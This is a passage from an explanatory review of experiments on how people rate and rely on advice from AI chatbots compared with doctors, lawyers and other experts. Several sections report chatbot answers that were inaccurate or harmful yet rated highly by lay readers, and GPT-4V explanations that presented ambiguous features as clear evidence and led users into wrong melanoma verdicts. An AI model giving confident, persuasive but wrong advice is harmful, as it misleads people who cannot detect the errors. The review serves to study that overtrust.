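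*Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used two kinds of rater and two kinds of question, while most comparisons use one of each. Seventeen oncologists across China supplied 4,257 records of text consultations with cancer patients. In 2,364 records, the patient wanted an explanation of symptoms or test results, which the researchers call patient education. In the other 1,893, the patient wanted help with a treatment decision. The researchers gave the patients' messages to GPT-4 in mid-2024. A panel of 20 cancer patients and a panel of three oncologists rated its replies alongside the original replies, in random order and with the chatbot's disclaimers removed.

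| Panel and measure | Education: doctors | Education: GPT-4 | Treatment decisions: doctors | Treatment decisions: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients: at least moderately trustworthy | 77.5% | 77.6% | 93.3% | 50.7% |
| Patients: at least moderately complete | 84.3% | 94.8% | 88.1% | 64.7% |
| Patients: median empathy score out of 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Oncologists: contains an error | 4.9% | 7.6% | 2.0% | 3.1% |
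| Oncologists: fully complete | 93.6% | 97.3% | 96.9% | 97.6% |

The patients trusted GPT-4 and the doctors equally on education questions, but trusted the doctors far more on treatment decisions. The oncologists found more errors in GPT-4's replies than in the doctors' on both kinds of question, and the gap was wider on education (2.7 percentage points) than on treatment decisions (1.1 points). The patients' ratings therefore do not suggest that they can tell when a chatbot's answers are less reliable.

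Bai and colleagues report the accuracy gap as statistically significant only for treatment decisions, but their published counts show a significant gap for education questions, not treatment decisions. In a standard chi-square test on those counts, the probability that chance alone would produce so large a gap is about 0.001 for education questions and about 0.1 for treatment decisions.

Something other than accuracy must have lowered the patients' trust in GPT-4's treatment advice, and missing context may be one cause. Many of the doctors were writing to patients they already knew, who left out their medical history because the doctor had it. GPT-4 had only the messages and no way to get more information. For example, when a patient with a history of breast cancer complained of persistent back pain, GPT-4 attributed it to muscles or joints, whereas a physician would have considered whether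 the cancer had spread. Patients may have noticed that such replies were generic, even if they could not tell whether the advice was wrong. They may also have recognised the chatbot's style, since the researchers removed little except its disclaimers.

The panels also disagreed about empathy. The three oncologists rated GPT-4 as more empathetic than the doctors on both kinds of question, while the patients rated the doctors higher on both, though only slightly on education. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's long, thorough replies seemed caring to an oncologist but confused patients looking for the main point. Clinicians' ratings are therefore an uncertain substitute for patients' own, which is a problem for the pooled results because many of those studies relied on clinicians. Patients do not always find doctors more empathetic, however, as the multiple sclerosis patients rated ChatGPT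 slightly higher than neurologists.

The patient panel was small, and all its members had consulted oncologists by text before. The doctors who wrote the original replies averaged only 5.2 years of experience, and the less experienced among them made most of the doctors' errors. More senior oncologists might have beaten GPT-4 by a wider margin.

### Legal advice from GPT-4o and from lawyers

In law, the main evidence comes from *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024), which reports three experiments with a total of 288 UK residents. All three used the same materials. The researchers wrote 18 questions on traffic, planning and property law, drawing on real ones from a Reddit forum. Three lawyers, one specialising in each area, answered the questions, and so did GPT-4o. Each participant read 18 answers, nine from the lawyers and nine from GPT-4o.

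In the first experiment, 100 people rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each answer. Half did not know who had written each answer, and they gave GPT-4o's answers an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. The other half saw each answer correctly labeled with its source, and their averages were 7.42 for GPT-4o and 7.30 for the lawyers, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

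The second experiment repeated the unlabelled version with 78 new participants. GPT-4o again scored higher, at 7.08 to 6.82. The preference therefore seems real, though small, at about a quarter to half a point on a nine-point scale. The evidence that labels remove the preference is much weaker. The two groups in the first experiment differed significantly on a standard test, but a method that weighs the evidence for a difference against the evidence for none barely favoured a difference.

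In the third experiment, 110 people rated how likely it was that a lawyer or an AI had written each answer. They could distinguish the two slightly better than chance. Given a random answer from a lawyer and a random one from GPT-4o, a participant would rate the lawyer's as more likely to be by a lawyer 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some participants in the first two experiments may have sensed which answers came from AI and still felt more willing to act on them.

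The lawyers' answers were longer than GPT-4o's (170 words on average, against 124), so length cannot explain this result. GPT-4o used more complex language, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. They also note that lawyers hedge because clients can sue them for bad advice, while language models tend to sound certain.

The researchers did not check whether any of the advice was correct. In one question, a council had refused a homeowner permission for a metal fence and objected to its colour. The lawyer said that a fence within the legal height limit needs no planning permission, and that the rules do not restrict its material or colour unless the property is listed or lies in a protected area. GPT-4o treated the refusal as correct and advised the homeowner to comply. Few lay readers could tell which answer was legally correct, so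 their ratings of willingness to act measure how persuasive the advice is. If GPT-4o's answer is wrong, a higher rating means that readers are more willing to follow incorrect advice.

### Personal advice, ethics and programming

Questions about relationships or moral dilemmas often have no agreed right answer, so readers' preferences are better evidence of quality there than in medicine or law. Piers Howe and colleagues took questions from newspaper and online advice columns for their 2023 study, *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*. Readers found ChatGPT's answers more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful than the columnists'. Readers still preferred ChatGPT's answers in a second experiment that kept them to the length of the columnists' replies. But most participants said they would rather have a human answer their own questions.

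Christian Terwiesch and Lennart Meincke of the Wharton business school ran a similar test in 2023 with dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They compared Appiah's published advice with GPT-4's. Three groups rated the usefulness of both: people recruited online, MBA students, and a panel of academics and clergy. The ratings did not differ significantly in any group. When the researchers made them choose, the online participants picked GPT-4's advice about 60% of the time, and the other two groups showed no clear preference.

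Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, tested newer models on questions about self-discipline from another Reddit forum. Raters who give everyday advice at work, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, ranked both GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular human reply, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on most measures, which suggests that a more capable model does not always write advice that people like better. The human replies came from forum users, so the study does not show how either model compares with a professional counsellor.

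In programming, unlike ethics, you can usually test whether an answer works. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Samia Kabir and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions with those on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and found incorrect information in 52% of the chatbot's answers. Twelve programmers who compared answers from the two sources preferred the human ones overall, but they chose ChatGPT's 35% of the time and overlooked its mistakes 39% of the time.

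Coding models have improved so much since that study that its error rate is out of date, but its result about the raters is more lasting. The raters had training in the field but still missed errors in answers they found thorough and well written. Lay users reading about tax or medication are less likely to notice such errors.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equally good"

The Wharton study's finding of "no significant difference" does not establish that GPT-4's ethical advice is as useful as Appiah's. It means that a gap as large as the one observed would not be surprising if there were really no difference. There may be no difference, or the study may have been too small or its ratings too varied to detect one.

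In *Professional Quality and Empathy of Responses Provided by AI and Dentists*, Pfeiffer-Grötz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) had 50 patients rate the empathy of answers from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and three dentists on a scale from 1 to 4. For a question about bleeding gums, ChatGPT and one of the dentists received the same average rating, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.49 to 0.49. The data were therefore compatible with ChatGPT being nearly half a point better or worse than that dentist, which is a lot on a scale only three points wide.

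To show that two sources are equally good for practical purposes, researchers need an equivalence test. They decide in advance on a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then test whether the data rule out a larger one. They usually calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check whether all of it lies within the margin on both sides of zero. This amounts to two tests, each with a 5% risk of error. One rules out that the AI is worse by more than the margin, and the other rules out that it is better by more than that.

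In the first experiment by Schneiders and colleagues, the 50 members of the labelled group gave GPT-4o an average score of 7.42 and the lawyers 7.30. The researchers did not run an equivalence test.

- The difference is 7.42 − 7.30 = 0.12.
- The published test statistic, 1.09, is the difference divided by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from one sample to another. The standard error is therefore 0.12 ÷ 1.09, or about 0.11.
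- The 95% confidence interval is 0.12 ± 2.01 × 0.11, or from about −0.10 to 0.34. It includes zero, so the difference is not significant.
- The 90% confidence interval is 0.12 ± 1.68 × 0.11, or from about −0.06 to 0.30.

The whole 90% interval lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the two sources count as equivalent with a margin of 0.5 points. They do not with a margin of 0.25, because the interval extends to 0.30. The margin reflects a judgement about how large a difference matters, and researchers must fix it before they see the results. Otherwise, they could choose one that gives the answer they want.

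In the second legal experiment, the researchers treated GPT-4o's lead of 0.26 points as a real and important preference. By that standard, the equivalence margin should be smaller than 0.26 points, and the labelled ratings then do not show equivalence. They still give moderate evidence for equal ratings, which is more than most reports of "no significant difference" provide. Schneiders and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, and it favoured "no difference" by nearly four to one.

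A successful equivalence test shows equivalence only in what the researchers measured. Two answers can be equivalent in perceived helpfulness to within a tenth of a point even if one contains a dangerous mistake.

### Whether a better rating means better advice

Ratings are weakest as evidence of an answer's value when the raters cannot recognise errors. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's answers to 100 real questions from a German medical website with those of the site's specialists. The 64 patients who rated the answers found GPT-4's more useful (4.04 against 2.98 out of 5). But physicians judged a few of GPT-4's answers potentially harmful, and according to Richter and colleagues, the patients could not identify which ones and rated them highly too. Shekar and colleagues likewise found that lay participants gave high ratings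 to AI answers that doctors had judged inaccurate.

A second difficulty is that the human answers often poorly represent what experts can do. A physician who writes an unpaid 52-word reply to a stranger on Reddit, without being able to examine them, is doing something quite different from seeing a patient. The three lawyers worked for free and had to write a single paragraph, which Schneiders and colleagues say lawyers rarely if ever do for a client. In the dental study, one dentist represented each level of experience, and all of them had to answer in four short sentences. Beating these answers shows that a chatbot writes better short replies than experts do under such conditions, which matters most to people whose only other option is an internet forum.

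Critics also suspect that raters reward length and warmth rather than substance, which the evidence supports only in part. In a study of breast reconstruction that Howcroft and colleagues include, raters found ChatGPT's full-length answers significantly more empathetic than the surgeons', but the difference was not significant when ChatGPT's answers were brief. But GPT-4o won with shorter answers in law, and ChatGPT kept its lead over the advice columnists at equal length. Tone is harder to separate from quality, because justified reassurance is part of good advice for a frightened patient.

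A single written reply also leaves out the specialist's follow-up questions, examination and knowledge of the patient, so a blind comparison tests experts without some of their main advantages. Experts did better against AI when they had some of those advantages. GPT-3.5 matched the bowel specialists on single questions but fell behind in longer exchanges, and cancer patients preferred the doctors most clearly where a good answer depended on the patient's history. The format also disadvantages chatbots, which could not ask questions either. Current models might do better in a real conversation.

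Trained raters have often preferred the AI too, which gives supporters of AI advice a good reply to the charge that untrained raters are easily impressed. The raters in the study by Ayers and colleagues were health professionals. In the dental study, 30 dentists gave ChatGPT an average of 3.50 out of 4 for professional quality, while none of the three dentists being rated scored above 2.21. The physicians in the German study rated GPT-4's answers as more correct than the specialists' (4.51 against 3.55 out of 5) and found fewer harmful suggestions in them. The doctors who rated GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave them better marks for accuracy and safety as well as for tone.

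This reply is convincing for the questions in those studies, which were general ones from the public that an expert could answer in a paragraph. It is less convincing for harder or more personal questions. The evaluators who checked answers to health professionals' drug queries found many more errors in ChatGPT's answers than in the experts', and the oncologists found somewhat more in GPT-4's replies to cancer patients. Both tests used models that companies have since replaced, so such errors may now be rarer. But lay users often cannot tell whether their question is a general one or a harder or more personal one.

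## Experiments that change only the adviser's label

People who open ChatGPT know that a machine is replying, unlike raters in a blind comparison. Labelling experiments measure how much that knowledge affects how people judge advice. Researchers give all participants the same advice, but tell some, chosen at random, that a doctor wrote it and the others that an AI did. A difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must therefore come from the label.

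Researchers usually discard the answers of participants who cannot say which label they saw, so their results apply to people who noticed the label. Some visitors to a real website would not notice it.

### Medical advice under different names

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people four short exchanges between a patient and an online adviser. The topics were giving up smoking, having a colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. GPT-3.5 drafted the advice, and a physician edited, expanded and checked it. The researchers told a third of the participants that the adviser was a physician, a third that it was an AI chatbot, and a third that it was a physician working with AI.

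In the first experiment, which had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities, people rated the advice less reliable and less empathetic when it was labelled as coming from AI rather than a physician. The standardised difference was 0.28 for reliability and 0.27 for empathy. At that size, a random person who saw the physician label would give a higher rating than a random person who saw the AI label about 58% of the time. The label did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand.

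The second experiment found the same pattern in 1,230 people who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. These participants also said how willing they would be to follow the advice, and the AI label lowered their willingness by at least 0.31 standard deviations. In both experiments, people rated advice labeled "human + AI" below advice labeled as a physician's.

At the end of the second experiment, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice. This was the only measure of what they did rather than what they said they would do. Of those who had seen the physician label, 19.3% saved the link, compared with 18.5% for AI and 22.9% for the combination. The differences were not significant, so the AI label did not clearly put people off. But with 410 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between physician and AI runs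 from about 6 percentage points in the physician's favour to about 5 in the AI's, so the label may still have had a modest effect. Participants could also save the link without intending to follow the advice.

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 1,502 US adults in July 2025. The experiment attributed the same advice to a registered nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. On a five-point scale, participants rated the credibility of the nurse's advice at 3.53 on average, compared with 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. The two AI scores did not differ significantly, so describing an AI as a medical specialist did not clearly raise its credibility. All three advisers scored above the midpoint for competence.

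Landrum and colleagues also varied the advice itself. Some participants read advice that fitted common expectations, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort, while others read accurate but surprising advice, such as treating acid reflux because the patient's circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. Expected advice scored 0.34 points higher for credibility, about the same as the nurse's lead over the two AIs. When participants rated whether the patient should follow the advice, the gap between expected and surprising advice (0.28 points on a four-point scale) was nearly twice the nurse's lead. Surprising advice lost the most credibility in the chest-pain case, where a mistake could be most serious. Lay users who judge advice by whether it sounds right may therefore reject correct advice, whether it comes from a nurse or a chatbot.

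People who were sceptical of doctors, agreeing for example that home remedies are often better than prescribed ones, tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, though the correlation was weak (0.18). Landrum and colleagues suggest that such people may accept AI because it is outside the medical profession. But sceptics did not rate ChatGPT more highly than other participants did, even though it is further outside the profession than an AI nurse.

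### Chatbot replies with a physician's name on them

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* reused the Reddit replies collected by Ayers and colleagues. It varied the real author and the stated author separately, so the label was false in half the combinations. Each of the 1,454 US participants imagined being the patient, read one question with one reply, and rated the reply from 1 to 5.

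| Who wrote the reply | Who participants thought wrote it | Empathy | Quality | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Physician | 3.65 | 4.19 | 3.94 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.94 | 3.58 |
| Physician | Physician | 2.58 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Physician | Chatbot | 2.33 | 3.10 | 2.76 |

Replies written by the chatbot scored an average of 1.02 points higher for empathy than those written by physicians, and labelling a reply as a physician's raised its score by 0.30. For trust, the figures were 0.82 and 0.36. The two effects added together, so chatbot replies labelled as a physician's scored highest on every measure. Chatbot replies also scored higher than physicians' replies when both were correctly labelled.

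The experiment's results call for some caution. The human replies were again brief forum posts, which are a weak standard of comparison for the chatbot's text. Also, 978 participants in the final analysis saw a physician label, while only 476 saw a chatbot label. The researchers had excluded about 1,000 people, partly for failing to name the stated author. If those exclusions caused the imbalance, the remaining groups may differ in more than the label.

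### Separating style from label in financial advice

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, varied the style of advice separately from its label. For each of eight financial scenarios, such as deciding whether to buy travel insurance or pay off a debt, they wrote three versions of the advice with the same figures, reasoning and recommendation. One version was impersonal and analytical, like an AI assistant's reply. Another had the measured tone of a certified financial planner, and the third read like a post in an online forum. Each of the 285 US adults judged four scenarios and saw either correct labels, no labels or wrong labels throughout.

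The planner's style scored better than the AI style on nine of ten measures, including trust and intended reliance (how comfortable people would feel following the advice). The table gives the differences in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Trust | Intended reliance | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's style instead of AI style | +0.24 | +0.23 | Yes |
| AI style, correctly labelled instead of unlabelled | +0.14 | +0.23 | No |
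| AI style, wrongly labelled as a planner's or a forum's instead of unlabelled | +0.28 | +0.29 | No |

Kapadia and colleagues conclude that correct labels added little to what readers could already tell from the style. Their study shows that style matters, but it is too small to show that labels matter less. In the table, the estimated effects of labels on trust and reliance are mostly as large as those of style. The label estimates are much less precise because each participant read all three styles but saw only one kind of labelling.

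Labels did clearly affect two other measures. People rated the AI-style advice as better suited to the person in the scenario, and higher in overall quality, when it had a wrong label than when it had none. A correct AI label also raised the suitability rating, which is hard to reconcile with a general prejudice against AI.

The planner's win is consistent with the many blind comparisons that chatbots have won. Kapadia and colleagues deliberately kept emotional validation out of the AI style, whereas the forum chatbot used more validation than the physicians did. The Kapadia result applies to a dry, analytical writing style that a chatbot can drop on request.

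### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists were studying reactions to machine advice long before chatbots, and they found two tendencies: algorithm aversion, which is choosing a human's judgement over an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more accurate, and algorithm appreciation, which is giving more weight to advice because it comes from an algorithm.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five experiments on forecasting. In the first, 361 people played a university admissions officer and used data from business students' applications to predict how well they had done. A statistical model made the same predictions. Some participants first practised on 15 students and saw the accuracy of their own forecasts, the model's, or both, while a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would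 decide a cash bonus.

People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it outperform them. Dietvorst and colleagues explain that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that participants who had not seen the model's errors chose it more often than the human forecaster. Later writers nevertheless often cite Dietvorst and colleagues' paper as proof that people distrust algorithms in general.

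In one of their own experiments, Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them advice and let them revise the guess. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. Some participants learned that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were accurate, since the algorithm simply took an average. The researchers then calculated the weight each person had given to the advice:

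weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

A score of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. The average was 0.45 when the advice was labelled as an algorithm's and 0.30 when it was labelled as other people's. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 in the first case and 149 in the second. People also preferred the algorithm's advice when forecasting how popular songs would be and whom a stranger would find attractive. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

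These founding studies are only indirectly about replacing an expert. The human alternative was usually the participant or another untrained person, and the advice was a number that the researchers could check. If Dietvorst and colleagues' explanation is right, aversion to algorithms also depends on seeing them fail. Buyers of a credence good, whose quality is hard to judge even after purchase, seldom see this.

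### When people prefer AI and when they prefer humans

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tried to reconcile the two findings with a meta-analysis of 163 studies and 82,078 participants. They argue that people consider whether the AI is more capable than a human at the task, and whether the task requires attention to them as individuals. Research assistants rated each study's task on both points. Participants preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations where it seemed more capable and personal attention seemed unnecessary, and preferred humans by 0.50 in all other cases. *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), from MIT Sloan, the business school of one of the researchers, gives predicting a product's sales as an example of a task where people prefer AI. Its example of a task where they prefer humans is diagnosing skin cancer, since patients often want a human doctor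 even when the AI is more accurate.

If this account is right, people will want a human for most professional advice, because they think of their illness or divorce as unlike anyone else's. They might prefer AI for a question with one answer for everybody, such as how compound interest works. The account fits the evidence well, but it rests on comparisons between studies that also differed in many other ways, and some of them were about robots rather than advice.

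A marketing meta-analysis by Manhui Jin and colleagues, *The Human Superiority Effect in Advice Taking*, separates people who must decide whether to take advice from bystanders who only evaluate it. People making the decision generally preferred human advice, while bystanders showed no significant preference. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* gives health plans as an example. People are more willing to adopt a plan recommended by a human, but when they don't have to act, they rate a plan from an AI just as highly. The preference for human advice was also weaker when the decision had little to do with the participant's own life.

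The medical experiments fit this only partly. Their participants all judged advice given to somebody else, yet they still rated it lower under an AI label. In the experiments by Reis and colleagues, the label affected willingness to follow the advice somewhat more than the other ratings, as Jin's distinction would suggest. In Landrum's experiment, however, it affected ratings of whether the patient should follow the advice less than ratings of credibility.

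In a third meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined two decades of experiments with 76,142 participants and found an average preference against AI of 0.21 standard deviations. They argue that this resistance varies with context, is changing quickly, and is often a product of how researchers study it, which is a reason to treat all such averages as provisional.

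### How people can prefer the AI's words and the human's name

People often prefer the AI's text in blind comparisons, which is compatible with their usual preference for advice labelled as human, because liking a text is separate from liking its source. In the forum experiment, which varied both the text and the name, participants preferred the chatbot's text but also preferred answers labelled as a physician's. In Howe's advice-column study, readers similarly preferred ChatGPT's answers, although 77% wanted a human to answer their own questions.

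Readers' overall preference depends on how strongly the text and the label each affect them. They liked the forum chatbot's text so much more than the human answers that an honest label reduced its advantage only slightly. If a specialist's answer were nearly as well written as the AI's, the label could determine which one readers prefer.

It is less clear whether the AI label lowers ratings or the human label raises them. Most of these experiments cannot separate the two effects, because every participant saw one label or the other. *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* found that knowing AI had helped to create a piece of persuasive writing did not lower people's opinion of its quality, which suggests that the human label raises ratings. In the finance experiment, which had an unlabelled group, a correct AI label also did not significantly lower ratings. In the legal experiment by Schneiders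 and colleagues, correct labels raised ratings for the lawyers more than ratings for GPT-4o.

### What the experiments imply for disclosure

If people trust advice more when it carries a human name, the most harmful practice is putting a false human name on AI advice. A company has a commercial reason to do this, since chatbot replies with a physician's name scored highest. It would gain less by leaving AI advice unlabelled.

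A doctor who checks an AI's draft adds real protection, but Reis and colleagues found that people rated such advice no higher than advice from AI alone. A clinic might therefore prefer not to disclose its use of AI. The wording of the disclosure may matter, as they also cite a study in which people trusted a combination of human and AI more when assured that humans would make the decisions.

Labelling advice as AI-generated does not by itself help users judge when to rely on it, because a chatbot's right and wrong answers carry the same label. The advice in both medical experiments was sound, so people who trusted it less because of the label were making a mistake. Kapadia and colleagues suggest that an AI label may at least make people read more critically, because their participants noticed more differences between the styles under an AI label than under a planner's. That analysis was only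 descriptive, and people who notice a style may still miss an error. Kapadia and colleagues recommend showing the reasoning, assumptions and calculations behind financial advice as well as its source.

Disclosure changes little for someone using ChatGPT, who already knows that the adviser is an AI. It matters more for a message in a clinic's portal or an article on a health website, which either a person or an AI could have written.

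### Why a stated preference may not predict use at home

Participants in a labelling experiment get the doctor's advice for free and as quickly as the AI's. Outside the experiment, a doctor may cost a day's wages or have no appointment until next week, so someone can prefer a doctor and still ask a chatbot. A modest difference in price or waiting time could outweigh a label effect of about 0.3 standard deviations.

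Labelling experiments also leave out the appeal of the chatbot's own words. Real users read those words and can ask further questions about them.

Familiarity with generative AI may also affect how people judge AI advisers. In Landrum's sample, 29% had never used generative AI and another 23% had tried it only once or twice. People with more experience thought better of the AI advisers, but they also thought better of the human nurse, so growing use may not close the gap between the AI advisers and the nurse.

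Jin and colleagues, however, found that people preferred humans most strongly when a decision was close to their own lives, so experiments about imaginary patients may understate how much someone with a frightening symptom wants a doctor. Whether that person waits for an appointment or acts on the chatbot's answer depends on what other help is available, which none of these experiments varied.

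## Experiments with wrong advice: do users notice?

The medical labelling experiments used only sound advice, so they could reveal only undertrust. To measure overtrust, researchers have to include some advice they know is wrong.

### Why some of the advice has to be wrong

Suppose ten people ask a chatbot the same question, get the right answer and follow it. Some may have compared the answer with what they already knew, while others would have followed any answer, and nobody can tell the two groups apart until the chatbot gives a wrong one.

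Many researchers therefore ask participants for their own answer first, show them the AI's answer, and let them choose again. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, used this method while developing a questionnaire about trust. They counted only the cases in which the two answers differed, because people who already agree with the AI cannot move towards it. Two rates then show how well people use the advice:

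- adoption of right advice: when the person was wrong and the AI was right, how often the person switched to the AI's answer
- resistance to wrong advice: when the person was right and the AI was wrong, how often the person kept their own answer.

Someone who follows all advice scores 100% on adoption of correct advice and 0% on resistance to wrong advice, and someone who ignores all advice scores the reverse. Calibrated reliance would bring both rates close to 100%. Asking people how much they trust the AI is a poor substitute for measuring these rates, since Kopka and colleagues point out that people may distrust a tool and still do what it recommends.

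Some researchers write the errors themselves. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) inserted plausible falsehoods into a chatbot's replies and checked how far these influenced the work that participants handed in. Others use a model's own mistakes, which specialists must first find by grading its answers.

### Medical answers graded by physicians

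Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took the second approach in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, which the journal *NEJM AI* published in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. They collected 150 questions from HealthTap, an online service where registered doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, answer them too. Four physicians judged whether everything in each GPT-3 answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". Based on their judgments, 56% of the answers were high in accuracy and 44% were low.

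Errors in AI medical advice can be hard to spot. In one example, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described the drainage tube that treats it. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to, and nothing in that cautious answer would alert a lay reader to the error.

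The researchers chose 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy GPT-3 answers and 30 low-accuracy ones, and ran three experiments in which each participant read ten of the answers. In the first, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They did no better than chance, guessing correctly 50% of the time for the doctors' answers, 53% for GPT-3's high-accuracy answers and 50% for its low-accuracy ones. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

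In the second experiment, 96 people imagined being the patient and rated the answers without knowing the source.

| Rating (1 to 5 unless shown as a percentage) | Doctors | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
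| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Participants rated the low-accuracy answers slightly above the doctors' answers on every measure, though none of these differences was significant. This result may be less alarming than it sounds, because the doctors' answers may have contained errors too. Six physicians who graded answers without knowing their sources found no significant difference in accuracy between the doctors' answers and GPT-3's. Three of the original graders, who did know the sources, marked GPT-3's answers significantly lower. The original graders also knew they were marking AI answers when they produced the 44% figure, so it may be too high. An answer could also count as low accuracy without a definite error if three of the four physicians marked it "maybe".

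Comparing GPT-3's better answers with its worse ones is a fairer test of whether people notice errors. Participants rated the better answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete, and were slightly more willing to follow them. Again, no difference was significant, so participants had at best a weak sense of which answers to doubt.

The third experiment, with 100 people, added labels giving each answer's source. Participants trusted GPT-3's high-accuracy answers more when they were labeled as a doctor's (4.55) than as AI's (4.10). The doctor label did not significantly change their trust in the low-accuracy answers.

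Current models are far more accurate than GPT-3. The answers in this study averaged fewer than 50 words, and participants could not ask follow-up questions. They also only stated what they would do about someone else's problem. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often people now act on bad medical advice, but they show that lay readers can find such advice convincing.

### When the AI explains its answer

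*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) recorded decisions instead of ratings. The study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, asked 623 people without medical backgrounds to look at 12 photographs each and decide whether each showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They judged every photograph with and without help from an image-recognition model. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was correct on 10 of the 12.

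AI help raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The effect depended on whether the AI was right and on what it showed the user. Some participants saw only its verdict and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the verdict, a set of similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can process images.

| What participants saw with the verdict | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | AI accuracy at which they cancel out |
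|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 | 63% |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | 62% |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | 61% |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | 61% |

In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department at Columbia University (DBMI), Orson Xu says written explanations led to a gain of "about 13%" when the AI was right and a decline of "about 21%" when it was wrong. These figures are percentage points, as the study's totals confirm. The AI was right in 10 of 12 cases, so the average change should be 13.4 × 10/12 − 21.1 × 2/12, or about 7.7 points, which matches the overall improvement the researchers report.

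The same arithmetic gives the break-even accuracy in the last column. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, the average change in the user's accuracy is:

13.4 × *p* − 21.1 × (1 − *p*)

The AI's advice leaves the average lay user's accuracy unchanged when *p*, the proportion of the time the AI is right, is 21.1 ÷ (13.4 + 21.1), or about 61% (62% with Xu's rounded figures). Accuracy improves if the AI is right more often than that and falls if it is right less often.

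The break-even point hardly varies between the four displays. Written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. On these figures, adding a written explanation to a bare verdict raises average accuracy as long as the AI is right more than about 58% of the time.

The calculation assumes that people would react to right and wrong verdicts in the same way no matter how often the AI erred, but they might stop listening to an AI that was wrong 39% of the time. It also assumes that users start with similar accuracy. Someone who already gets 95% right can improve by at most 5 percentage points, but could get much worse by following wrong advice.

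Finally, it treats all mistakes as equally harmful. Most of the improvement in this study came from recognising harmless moles, which can spare someone a needless appointment, while missing a melanoma can be fatal. If an error that the AI causes did five times as much harm as one it prevents, the AI would have to be right about 89% of the time to prevent as much harm as it caused.

GPT-4V rarely invented a symptom in its explanations. More often, it presented an ambiguous feature as clear support for the verdict. In one case, the image model misclassified a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign, so a lay reader who checked a health website would have found the explanation confirmed. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions given to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident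 tone. A newer or more cautious model might also mislead people less.

### Physicians resist some errors and accept others

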